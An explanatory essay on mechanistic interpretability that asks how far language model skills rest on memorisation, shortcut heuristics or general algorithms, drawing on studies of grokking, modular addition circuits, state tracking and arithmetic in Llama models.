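# How much of language model competence rests on shortcut heuristics rather than general algorithms

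## What is the difference between a shortcut, a heuristic and an algorithm inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers choose an architecture, and training then adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network's predictions fit a large body of text. The trained model can add numbers, translate and write software, but nobody wrote the procedures it uses to do so. A correct answer may therefore come from a stored copy of that answer, from a combination of many narrow rules, or from a single procedure that would work for any input of the same kind.

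Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which of these happens by examining a model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this approach with behavioural evaluation, which treats the model as a black box and compares its outputs with the right answers. Both kinds of evidence are relevant, but neither is enough on its own to answer the question.

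### How a transformer predicts a token

Today's language models are mostly transformers, a design from 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running total at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

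Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP. If h is the vector in the residual stream, and one leaves out a rescaling step, a layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

Both parts only add to the vector, so the vector at the top of the network equals the starting vector plus everything the layers added. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one component contributed to the output.

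Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It converts the match between the query and each key into weights that sum to one, then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the current position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives an example in which heads bring information from "Golden Gate" to the position of "bridge", so that the model can treat it as one particular bridge.

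MLP neurons work within a single position. The MLP computes MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are offsets, and σ is a function that suppresses weak signals. Each row of W₁ detects an input pattern for one neuron. When the pattern is present, the neuron fires and adds its column of W₂ to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. This makes a neuron close to an if-then rule. Beckmann and Queloz describe an idealised neuron that fires for the Golden Gate Bridge and adds the information "in San Francisco". Many real neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, usually a direction in the space of possible vectors.

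After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, and every pass uses the same number of layers, so an 18-layer model applies 18 layers to both an easy word and a hard sum. A calculation with more dependent steps than layers will not fit into one pass unless the model can do some of the steps in parallel. The model can also spread the calculation over several passes through chain of thought, in which it writes intermediate reasoning as text before its answer and uses that text as input on later passes.

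### Coverage and compactness

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define an algorithm in the usual way, as a finite set of rules or operations for transforming inputs into outputs. This is too loose for the dispute about language models, because a list of stored answers satisfies it. Here, an algorithm means one procedure whose steps give the right output for every input in a stated domain. Memorisation means storing particular inputs with their outputs, with no rule that extends to new inputs. Memorisation is not in itself a defect. A model has to have stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France, because it could not calculate "Paris" from the word "France".

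A heuristic is a rule that covers only some inputs, or that only makes the right answer more likely. A bag of heuristics is many such rules whose contributions, in no fixed order, add up to the answer. The residual stream suits this arrangement because many components add their contributions to it, and the model tends to output the token with the highest total.

Sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 show how the three differ. A table with 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries gets every sum right. So does a set of 500 overlapping rules. One hundred of them, one for each pair of final digits, give the last digit of the sum. The other 400 divide the numbers from 0 to 99 into twenty bands of five and, for each pair of bands, narrow the sum to nine consecutive values. For 47 + 38, the bands 45–49 and 35–39 put the sum between 80 and 88, the final digits 7 and 8 make it end in 5, and only 85 meets both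 conditions. Nine consecutive numbers never include two with the same last digit, so the rules together determine all 10,000 sums, although no single rule determines any. Parity rules (odd plus even gives odd) add nothing if the other rules work reliably, but they would help to outweigh an error in a network where rules sometimes misfire.

Column addition as taught in school needs only the hundred single-digit sums, a rule for carrying, and the instruction to move one column left and repeat.

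| Mechanism | Size | A two-digit sum left out of training | 347 + 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored answers | 10,000 entries | No better than a guess | No entry, so an error without a pattern |
| Overlapping rules | About 500 rules | Correct, if other sums taught the rules | Ends in 5 and is odd, but the size is wrong |
| Column addition with carries | 100 single-digit sums, a carry rule, repetition | Correct | 585 |

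This example shows the difference between coverage, which is how wide a range of inputs a mechanism gets right, and compactness, which is how little machinery it needs. The debate often merges the two. All three mechanisms have full coverage of the two-digit sums, yet the table is twenty times the size of the rule set. A mechanism can also be compact and narrow. The rule that a number plus zero equals itself is shorter than anything in the table above, and it covers 199 of the 10,000 sums. A general procedure can also be bulky. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so a step that has to recur in a later layer needs a second copy there. We therefore can't infer that a model's machinery is compact because its answers generalise, or that its answers will fail because its machinery is bulky.

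A perfect score on two-digit sums would not reveal which mechanism a model had. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make the general point that many different algorithms can solve the same task. They do not conclude that behaviour is uninformative, and recommend looking at edge cases and at how performance breaks down. The three-digit column is a test of that kind: an answer of 415, wrong but with the right last digit, would suggest rules. It has a limit, though. A model that had also trained on three-digit sums might have size rules for those as well, and the tester would have to move on to four digits. (Real models do seem to have machinery of this sort. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* is the title of a 2024 paper that attributes their arithmetic to a bag of heuristics.)

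### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a heuristic that depends on an incidental correlation in the training data. It works on similar data but fails when the correlation is absent. The last-digit rule is a heuristic but not a shortcut, because it holds for all whole numbers, whatever the data.

The term "shortcut" comes from work on image recognition that predates current language models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules that a network might learn into nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training examples. Some of those also work on new examples from the same source, which excludes pure memorisation. Fewer still also work on data that differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that works on new examples from the same source but fails on systematically different data. In a toy example from the paper,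 a three-layer network learned to tell stars from moons using training images that always showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but performed at chance when the layout changed, because it had learned location instead of shape.

Geirhos and colleagues also collect cases from practice. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but missed them on beaches. A system for detecting pneumonia did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. Nothing in the training data marks such a rule as wrong. They note that the network likewise could not infer from the stars and moons that the experimenters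 had shape in mind. They add that a convolutional network, a design that treats all parts of an image alike, could not have taken the location shortcut, so the available shortcuts depend on the architecture as well as the data.

The best-known demonstration in language came a year earlier. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by understanding the grammar, or by using the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. The rule fails on "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but does not imply "The actor paid the judge". In MNLI, the standard training set, 2,158 examples supported this word-overlap rule and only 261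 contradicted it, so learning a better rule would have improved a model's training accuracy very little.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Half of the pairs fit word overlap or one of two narrower rules, and half break them. They kept every sentence plausible and used verbs that had occurred in suitable constructions in the training data, so that strange content or unknown usage could not explain a failure. They tested four models that scored well on MNLI's own test, including BERT, then among the strongest language models. All four got nearly every pair right where the rule gave the right answer, but where it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases.

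Chance on these pairs was 50%, so a model that was confused would have scored near that. BERT scored near zero, so it must have been applying something like the rule consistently. Its accuracy still varied by sentence type, with 39% on one type of overlap sentence and 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data rather than to an inability of the network, because BERT did well on other tests that require telling subject from object, and because adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced the errors.

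BERT's scores are no guide to the models of 2026, because it is tiny by present standards and the researchers had fine-tuned it on a single dataset. But the test design is still useful. Researchers name the rule they suspect a model is using, then build cases in which that rule gives the wrong answer.

### The tools and their limits

HANS tests a model under distribution shift, meaning that the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Such tests are easy to run and work on any model, including one whose weights are secret. If a model fails in a systematic pattern, that can show it isn't using an algorithm that works across the wider domain. Success is weaker evidence, because a model could pass any finite set of questions with a rule that would fail on the next one. The remaining tools examine the model's internal computations.

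A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the model, records the activation vector x at some layer, and fits weights w and an offset b so that the sign of w·x + b separates inputs with a property from those without it. If the probe works on new inputs, the information is present at that layer in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. A probe for the last digit of a sum would succeed whether the model adds by columns or relies on the 500 rules. A probe for "politician" trained on badly chosen contrasts may also have learned to detect "person" instead.

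To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene in its computation. In activation patching, they overwrite some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In a simple example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token position inserts the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough, in this context, to carry the difference between the two answers.

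The phrase "in this context" is an important qualification. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, notes that the choice of altered prompt in effect defines the task under study. For example, patching between 47 + 31 and 47 + 32 will find the components that handle last digits but may miss those that handle size. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing how the prompt is altered or how the effect is measured could lead to different conclusions about which components matter.

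Ablation tests whether a model needs a component by setting that component's output to zero or to its average. If performance collapses, the component mattered, but if performance holds, the component may have been irrelevant or other components may have compensated for its loss. Interpretability researchers call this compensation the hydra effect. Ablation results are harder to interpret when the model relies on a bag of heuristics, because removing one rule among hundreds may barely change performance.

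With patching and ablation, researchers can look for a circuit, a subset of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. They usually judge it by circuit faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. If the full model gets 100 sums right and the circuit alone gets 90, faithfulness is 90%. High faithfulness shows which components do the work on the sampled inputs, but not what kind of computation they perform, because a circuit made of 500 narrow rules can be as faithful as one that carries digits. Barez and colleagues add that a circuit may capture only part of the underlying computation, and that researchers find it hard to confirm that a circuit is sufficient or the only one that fits.

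An attribution graph gives a more detailed picture of how a model processes a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced the method on an 18-layer model, replaces the MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then traces how features influence one another and the output. The graph can reveal intermediate steps that no one had thought to look for. But it describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original, and the steps may differ on other prompts.

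Each of these results is weak evidence on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, argues that a proposed circuit should be accepted only when several findings agree: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used to find the circuit. The last finding matters most for telling algorithms from heuristics, but the new examples need to come from outside the familiar range.

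### Who disagrees, and why forecasters care

Some people see language models as collections of surface patterns, which Beckmann and Queloz call the deflationary view. In the simplest form of this view, a model does what older systems did when they counted which words tend to follow which, but on a vastly larger scale. In a more generous form, it has a broad stock of heuristics built on shallow correlations. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* reaches a related conclusion about arithmetic by classifying individual neurons according to the rules they implement.

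Keller and Eisenmann reject the deflationary view. They point to circuits that support multi-step symbolic reasoning, and argue that a simple training objective does not imply a simple mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz also reject it, but they think the higher mechanisms exist alongside memorised fragments and crude heuristics in the same model. For them, the useful question is which mechanism the model relies on for a given task. That seems the right way to frame the issue, and it replaces a dispute about the nature of language models with many empirical questions. Most of these are still unanswered. Eberle and colleagues say that there are few studies of the algorithms models actually use.

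How much models rely on heuristics rather than general algorithms matters for forecasts of progress because it affects how much more efficient training could become. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of skill, and more algorithmically efficient if it needs less training compute. Forecasters often measure progress in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If present models acquire their skills as thousands of separate rules, each of which takes many examples to learn, a design that found the general procedure directly might reach the same skill with far less data and compute. Capability could then jump sharply without any new hardware. Eberle and colleagues hope that understanding models' algorithms will lead to more sample-efficient training and new architectures,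 and they cite brains as proof that much more efficient learners are possible.

The argument depends on how compact the model's machinery is, not on how many cases it covers. It holds only if a smaller procedure could do the same task. Such a procedure clearly exists for addition. But for the capitals of the world, the idioms of a language or the quirks of a software library, much of the machinery's size may come from facts that any design would have to store.

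## When does training produce a general algorithm instead of memorised answers?

Researchers can study this question most closely in very small networks, where they can interpret almost everything that training produced. A common task is modular addition, in which totals wrap round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. A network can get these sums right by memorising each answer or by using one short procedure for all of them. There are finitely many sums, so researchers can test the network on every one they held back from training.

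Small networks often memorise their training examples first and learn a general algorithm later. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that a network could answer all its training examples correctly but fail on held-out ones for a long time, then start getting those right too without any new data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

### Addition on a circle

To find out what changes inside such a network, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which penalises large weights and so shrinks any that the network doesn't need to fit the training data. The network soon answered all the training sums correctly, but its accuracy on the others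 stayed low until it had gone through the training set about 10,000 times. It then rose to nearly 100%, which a table of stored answers can't explain.

The procedure they found in the weights, which later papers call the Clock, places each number on a circle. The vector for a number a contains the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number. With k = 1, each number is 1/113 of a turn further round the circle than the last, and with k = 14 it is 14/113 of a turn further. Whatever the frequency, 113 steps lead back to the starting point, so numbers wrap round automatically at 113.

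Adding two numbers now means adding their angles. The network has coordinates instead of angles, and its attention heads and MLP neurons combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

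A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens only if a+b−c is a multiple of 113, so the correct remainder gets the highest score.

For example, 10 + 3 = 1 on an ordinary clock face, where each step is 30°. The number 10 lies at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 lies at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) lies at 30°, the position of 1. The score for 1 is 0.866² + 0.5² = 1. Its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

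Modulo 113 the numbers are much closer together. At frequency 1, the neighbours of the correct remainder would score 0.998, and a little noise could put one of them ahead. The trained network instead added up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Only the correct remainder reaches the maximum on all five. With equal weights, it scores 5 in total and the next number up scores about −2.

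Nanda and colleagues had unusually thorough evidence that the network works this way. The vectors for the numbers had sizeable components at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 responded almost entirely to a single frequency. The cosine formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output sharply increased the network's error, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. However, the domain is closed, because the network has one learned vector for each of its 113 numbers and cannot take any other number as input.

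They also tracked the Clock's growth by measuring the network's performance throughout training, both with only the five frequencies and without them. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes through the data. The Clock formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on the test sums hardly changed. Then weight decay removed the memorised answers, and the test error suddenly dropped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the general solution as hampered until then by noise from the memorised one. A test score can therefore jump long after the procedure behind the jump began to form.

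### A second solution to the same task

Models other than transformers can also learn the Clock. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds grokking and the same trigonometric identities in a small diffusion model, a type of image generator, that adds numbers presented as pictures. But Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that a transformer can add perfectly without a Clock.

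The Clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, and attention is well suited to that. Zhong and colleagues trained a version in which attention was constant, so that it could only average its inputs. This network also put the numbers on circles, but it went on to use the midpoint between the two points:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets points at half the summed angle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same remainder therefore lie on one line through the centre, some on each side of the centre. Each possible answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name Pizza.

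The network still has to treat opposite slices alike and turn half the angle into the whole one. Absolute values do both, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. They are also cheap to compute, because two neurons are enough, one that fires for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. The resulting score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On a twelve-hour face with a single circle, the correct answers get these scores:

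| Sum modulo 12 | Midpoint | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | (0.93, 0.25) | 1 | 0.97 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | (−0.93, −0.25) | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | (0.25, 0.07) | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

A Pizza network with one circle fails when the two inputs lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both pairs have the centre as their midpoint. Modulo 59 there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause almost as much trouble. When Zhong and colleagues cut their Pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. Its accuracy was 91.4% with three circles, which each put different pairs of numbers opposite each other, and 100% with the complete network. A Clock network cut down to three circles still scored 100%.

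The Pizza mechanism has features of both an algorithm and a bag of heuristics. Each circle is a rule that handles only some input pairs well, but the complete network adds the circles together and gives the right output for every input in its domain. It uses very few rules, and they all follow one principle. A mechanism can therefore add up partial rules, as a bag of heuristics does, and still be general and compact.

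Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one solution to the other by changing how much of the attention mechanism they kept. Stronger attention favoured the Clock, and wider layers favoured the Pizza. Some networks seemed to mix the two, and many used neither. Of the transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer arranged their numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyse in detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies these solutions, so they may be more alike than they look.

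Earlier analyses of networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime found that they used nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier procedure than the Clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the analysts' choice of coordinates. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of some fixed base, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves the remainder 5. When the numbers are sorted by exponent, the network uses few frequencies and adds exponents much as the Clock adds numbers. So when researchers find no simple procedure in a model, the model may be using a bag of heuristics, or they may have looked in the wrong coordinates.

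### Why memorisation gives way

Nanda and colleagues' network had already answered every training sum correctly when the Clock began to form, so a lack of correct answers cannot have driven the change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, locate the cause in the cost of producing those answers. Training minimises

total loss = prediction error + α × ½‖θ‖²,

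where ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every answer is right, the network can reduce its prediction error by giving the right answers higher scores, and so more confidence. Higher scores normally need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient, in Varma and colleagues' sense, if it produces high scores from small weights, and training gradually shifts weight from inefficient circuits to efficient ones.

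A memorising circuit has to store something for each additional example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. The Clock is equally efficient for 4,000 sums and 12,000. There should therefore be a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient and above which the general solution is. Grokking also requires the network to learn the memorising circuit faster than the general one, because otherwise generalisation would not be delayed.

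Varma and colleagues tested this account on modular addition. Networks trained on random answers, which could only be memorised, needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks with the general solution did not. The researchers also predicted an effect that nobody had reported. If a network that has grokked trains further on a subset below the critical size, it should lose its general ability, because memorising the subset takes smaller weights than the general solution. Accuracy on the held-out sums did fall from near-perfect to near zero around a threshold, and the strength of weight decay made no difference, as the theory implies. Near the critical size, the two circuits should need weights of similar size. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training sums, at least six ended with a clear mixture of the two, one of them at 83% accuracy. Those dataset sizes were slightly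 above the estimated threshold, so for this task a little over a tenth of all possible sums was enough to favour the general solution.

This is a strong result, since predictions of surprising behaviour are rare in this field, but it is incomplete. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though more slowly, and Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has some similar built-in preference for small weights. Models can also generalise without the long delay. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, training and test error fell together.

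Efficiency in this account refers to the size of the weights. It does not directly measure sample efficiency, and a network may make thousands of passes through its data before it arrives at the circuit with smaller weights. The account also applies only where a general solution exists, and there is none for facts such as the capitals of the world.

The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes experiments on networks that learn single facts, such as who someone's mother is and where each person works, and facts that follow from two of these, such as where someone's mother works. The more derived facts the training data contained for each single fact, the sooner the networks switched from memorising to combining facts. Networks also switch sooner if they start with smaller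 weights or train with stronger weight decay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) changes the architecture instead, restricting a network's geometry so that it has less freedom to memorise, on the expectation that it will then skip the long memorising phase.

### Long processes in few layers

Modular addition takes two inputs, but many things a language model should track, such as the position of a piece in a game or the value of a variable in a program, change step by step over a long text. The simplest case is a light switch. Each input either toggles the switch or leaves it alone, and the model must determine whether the light is on after a hundred inputs. An obvious algorithm updates the state a hundred times, but a six-layer transformer has too few layers for a hundred steps that each depend on the last.

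*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer can find the state of an automaton without computing every state in sequence. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. A transformer can combine the effects of inputs 1 and 2, of inputs 3 and 4, and so on, then combine the results in pairs again. Seven rounds cover 100 inputs. Liu and colleagues proved that such a solution exists for every finite automaton, with the number of layers growing only with the logarithm of the input length. For a large class of automata, the number of layers need not grow at all. One layer is enough to track a light switch that each input either toggles or leaves alone, because attention can count the toggles and the MLP can decide whether that number is odd.

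They call these solutions shortcuts because the solutions skip steps. Unlike shortcuts that rely on incidental correlations, the constructions in the proofs are exact. Trained networks came close to that accuracy. On each of 19 automata, with sequences of 100 inputs, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% right on new sequences of the same kind. The networks saw at most a million sequences, and the light switch alone has about 10³⁰ possible sequences, so they can't have succeeded by memorising whole sequences.

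The same networks became less accurate on the light switch task when toggles were rarer or more common than in training, and much less accurate on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues suspected the step that decides whether the number of toggles is odd or even, and found that accuracy did depend on that number. In their training data half the inputs were toggles, so a sequence of 100 nearly always contained between 35 and 65. A network can handle those cases with a general way of counting and a short memorised list that marks 48 as even and 49 as odd but has no entry for 90. If that is what happened, one circuit combined a general procedure with a lookup table, and a test on sequences like those in training would not have revealed the lookup table. A recurrent network, which applies the same update at every input, remained perfectly accurate throughout, as did transformers that Liu and colleagues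 trained to write out each intermediate state.

Real language models can acquire more than one solution to a problem of this type. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small Pythia and GPT-2 models, some pretrained on ordinary text and others starting untrained, to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 reshuffles. Activation patching and linear probes suggested two mechanisms. In one, the model combined neighbouring reshuffles, then neighbouring groups of these, and so on through the layers, much as in Liu and colleagues' construction. None of the models seemed to follow the objects one reshuffle at a time.

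Other models began with a heuristic. Every reshuffle is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of two-object swaps. By counting the odd reshuffles, a model can tell whether the final order is odd or even, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects. These models then found the exact order by combining groups of reshuffles. The odd-or-even rule is always true, so it isn't a shortcut, but it can't identify the final order on its own.

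Both types of model were accurate up to about the length of the training sequences, then deteriorated steeply. The models without the heuristic generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The models with it lost the exact order first, but for some further length their wrong orders were still correctly odd or even. These errors are the same kind of clue as a wrong sum with the right last digit.

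The order of the training examples alone sometimes determined which mechanism a model learned. Model size had little effect. Pythia models tended to learn the purely associative method if they had first been trained on text, and the odd-or-even method otherwise, while GPT-2 models split about evenly in both cases. Li and colleagues could also influence the choice through earlier training. Models first trained to predict whether an ordering was odd or even kept using that rule, and new models first trained on artificial documents with a simple topic structure always learned the associative method. A model can therefore keep a method it learned early even when it could learn a better one. Li and colleagues caution that their measurements are consistent with these two mechanisms but do not prove them, and that the real computations are probably more complicated.

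### Which procedures extend to longer inputs

Transformers often fail on sequences longer than those they were trained on, but not always. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers. The models then counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. The rule for counting is the same at any length: stop if the last number written is the target, and otherwise write the next one.

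Zhou and colleagues tried to identify which tasks behave like this in general. They used RASP-L, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to things a transformer does easily. Each line of a program translates into at most one layer, and loops are not allowed. They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution is simple enough to write in RASP-L, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails elsewhere. Such a shorter program would be a shortcut in the sense used for image classifiers and word overlap, except that simplicity here means simplicity for a transformer. School addition seems simple to people, but carrying from right to left requires a loop, which RASP-L does not allow.

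The evidence fits well. According to the summary in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), counting, sorting, finding the most frequent item and copying a sequence without repeats extended to longer inputs, but addition, parity (the light switch) and copying sequences with repeats did not. Zhou and colleagues then got addition and parity to extend too by changing the format of the problems. *Looped Transformers* instead changes the architecture so that a model can run the same layers as many times as the problem requires, which also improved results on longer inputs.

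I would not lean on the conjecture too heavily, however good its record.

 

A task counts as hard when nobody has written a short program for it, but one may still exist. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether a short program is necessarily easy to learn when one does exist, because a large transformer starts out as a chaotic mixture of many computations. Zhou and colleagues offer the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that trained models contain these programs.

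Copying a sequence shows why repeated items matter. If no item occurs twice, a model can search the original for the item it has just written, then write the one that follows. A repeated item makes this search ambiguous because it matches two positions. Language models trained on ordinary text contain a circuit for this procedure, called an induction head, which needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came just before. The later head looks for a position where that record matches the current token and copies the token it finds there. If a story has introduced a "Mr Quarrendish" and the model has just produced the first token of his name again, the induction head raises the score of the second token.

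The procedure is a general way of copying, since it works for names that never occurred in training, but it is only a heuristic for predicting text, because a word may be followed by something different the next time it appears. Varma and colleagues note that Olsson and colleagues (2022) used induction heads to explain an abrupt change during the training of language models. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who found that models trained without weight decay later replaced this use of the context with information stored in their weights, while those trained with weight decay kept it. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency also explains this result, but they have not tested it.

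### What changes in a large model

Researchers have since reported Clock-like circles in large language models, but the conditions that led a small network to learn the Clock algorithm are unusual. Nanda and colleagues studied one task that one circuit could solve, and they needed a lot of manual work to understand that circuit. Varma and colleagues point out that modular addition has an efficient general solution and an inefficient memorised one, with nothing in between. They expect a language model to have many families of circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. If a moderately efficient rule covers most cases, the pressure to learn a fully general procedure may be weak, and the sharp transition may never happen.

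The data differ too. Nanda and colleagues trained their network thousands of times on the same few thousand sums, which made up almost a third of all possible inputs. Ordinary text covers a tiny share of possible sentences, and developers usually repeat most of it only a few times. According to Pan and colleagues, natural text often contains too few derived facts per single fact for a model to switch from memorising facts to combining them, although researchers can make up the shortfall with artificial ones.

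It is also unclear whether a model uses the mechanism it learns for a clean artificial task on other tasks. Many problems that involve tracking a changing situation are mathematically equivalent to shuffling five objects, but Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same circuits to follow events in a story. Pan and colleagues report that in large-scale pretraining, grokking happens at different times for different domains, depending on how difficult and varied the data are. A partly trained model may therefore have a general procedure for one kind of problem and little more than stored answers for another.

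## How do large language models add two numbers?

Researchers have looked harder for a general procedure inside full-sized language models on addition than on any other task, because they can work out in advance what each candidate mechanism would do. A transformer can learn an algorithm for addition. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small one on six-digit addition until it was accurate, then reverse-engineered the algorithms it had learned. That model was trained only on sums, whereas a large language model's training data contains sums scattered through text that is mostly about other things.

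Most detailed studies use short sums whose answer is a single token. In Meta's Llama 3 models, for instance, every whole number from 0 to 999 has its own token. The model must therefore produce the whole answer in one forward pass, without writing down a carry.

### Many small contributions to one answer

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* studies four models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The researchers gave them no extra training in arithmetic and prompted them with bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers from 0 to 300 and all four basic operations. Both Llama models got 97% of the additions right, Pythia 30% and GPT-J 23%. The mechanism looked similar in all four, but the evidence that it explains competence comes mainly from the Llama models.

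To find the circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with those from a different prompt. For example, they patched activations from "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =". They counted a component as important if the swap made 158, the correct answer, less likely and 38, the answer to the other prompt, more likely. In Llama3-8B, six attention heads and the MLPs were enough for addition. Faithfulness, measured as the score of the correct answer relative to the highest score, averaged 0.96 over the four operations.

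The first MLP layer processes each number separately and marks some of its properties. One neuron in this layer fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from about layer 16 of 32 onwards, so the MLPs in the second half of the network appear to compute the answer.

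Only a small share of a model's neurons matter for arithmetic. When researchers kept 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the rest with their average activations, faithfulness stayed high. The important neurons vary by operation, and the sets for any two operations overlapped by only 54% on average.

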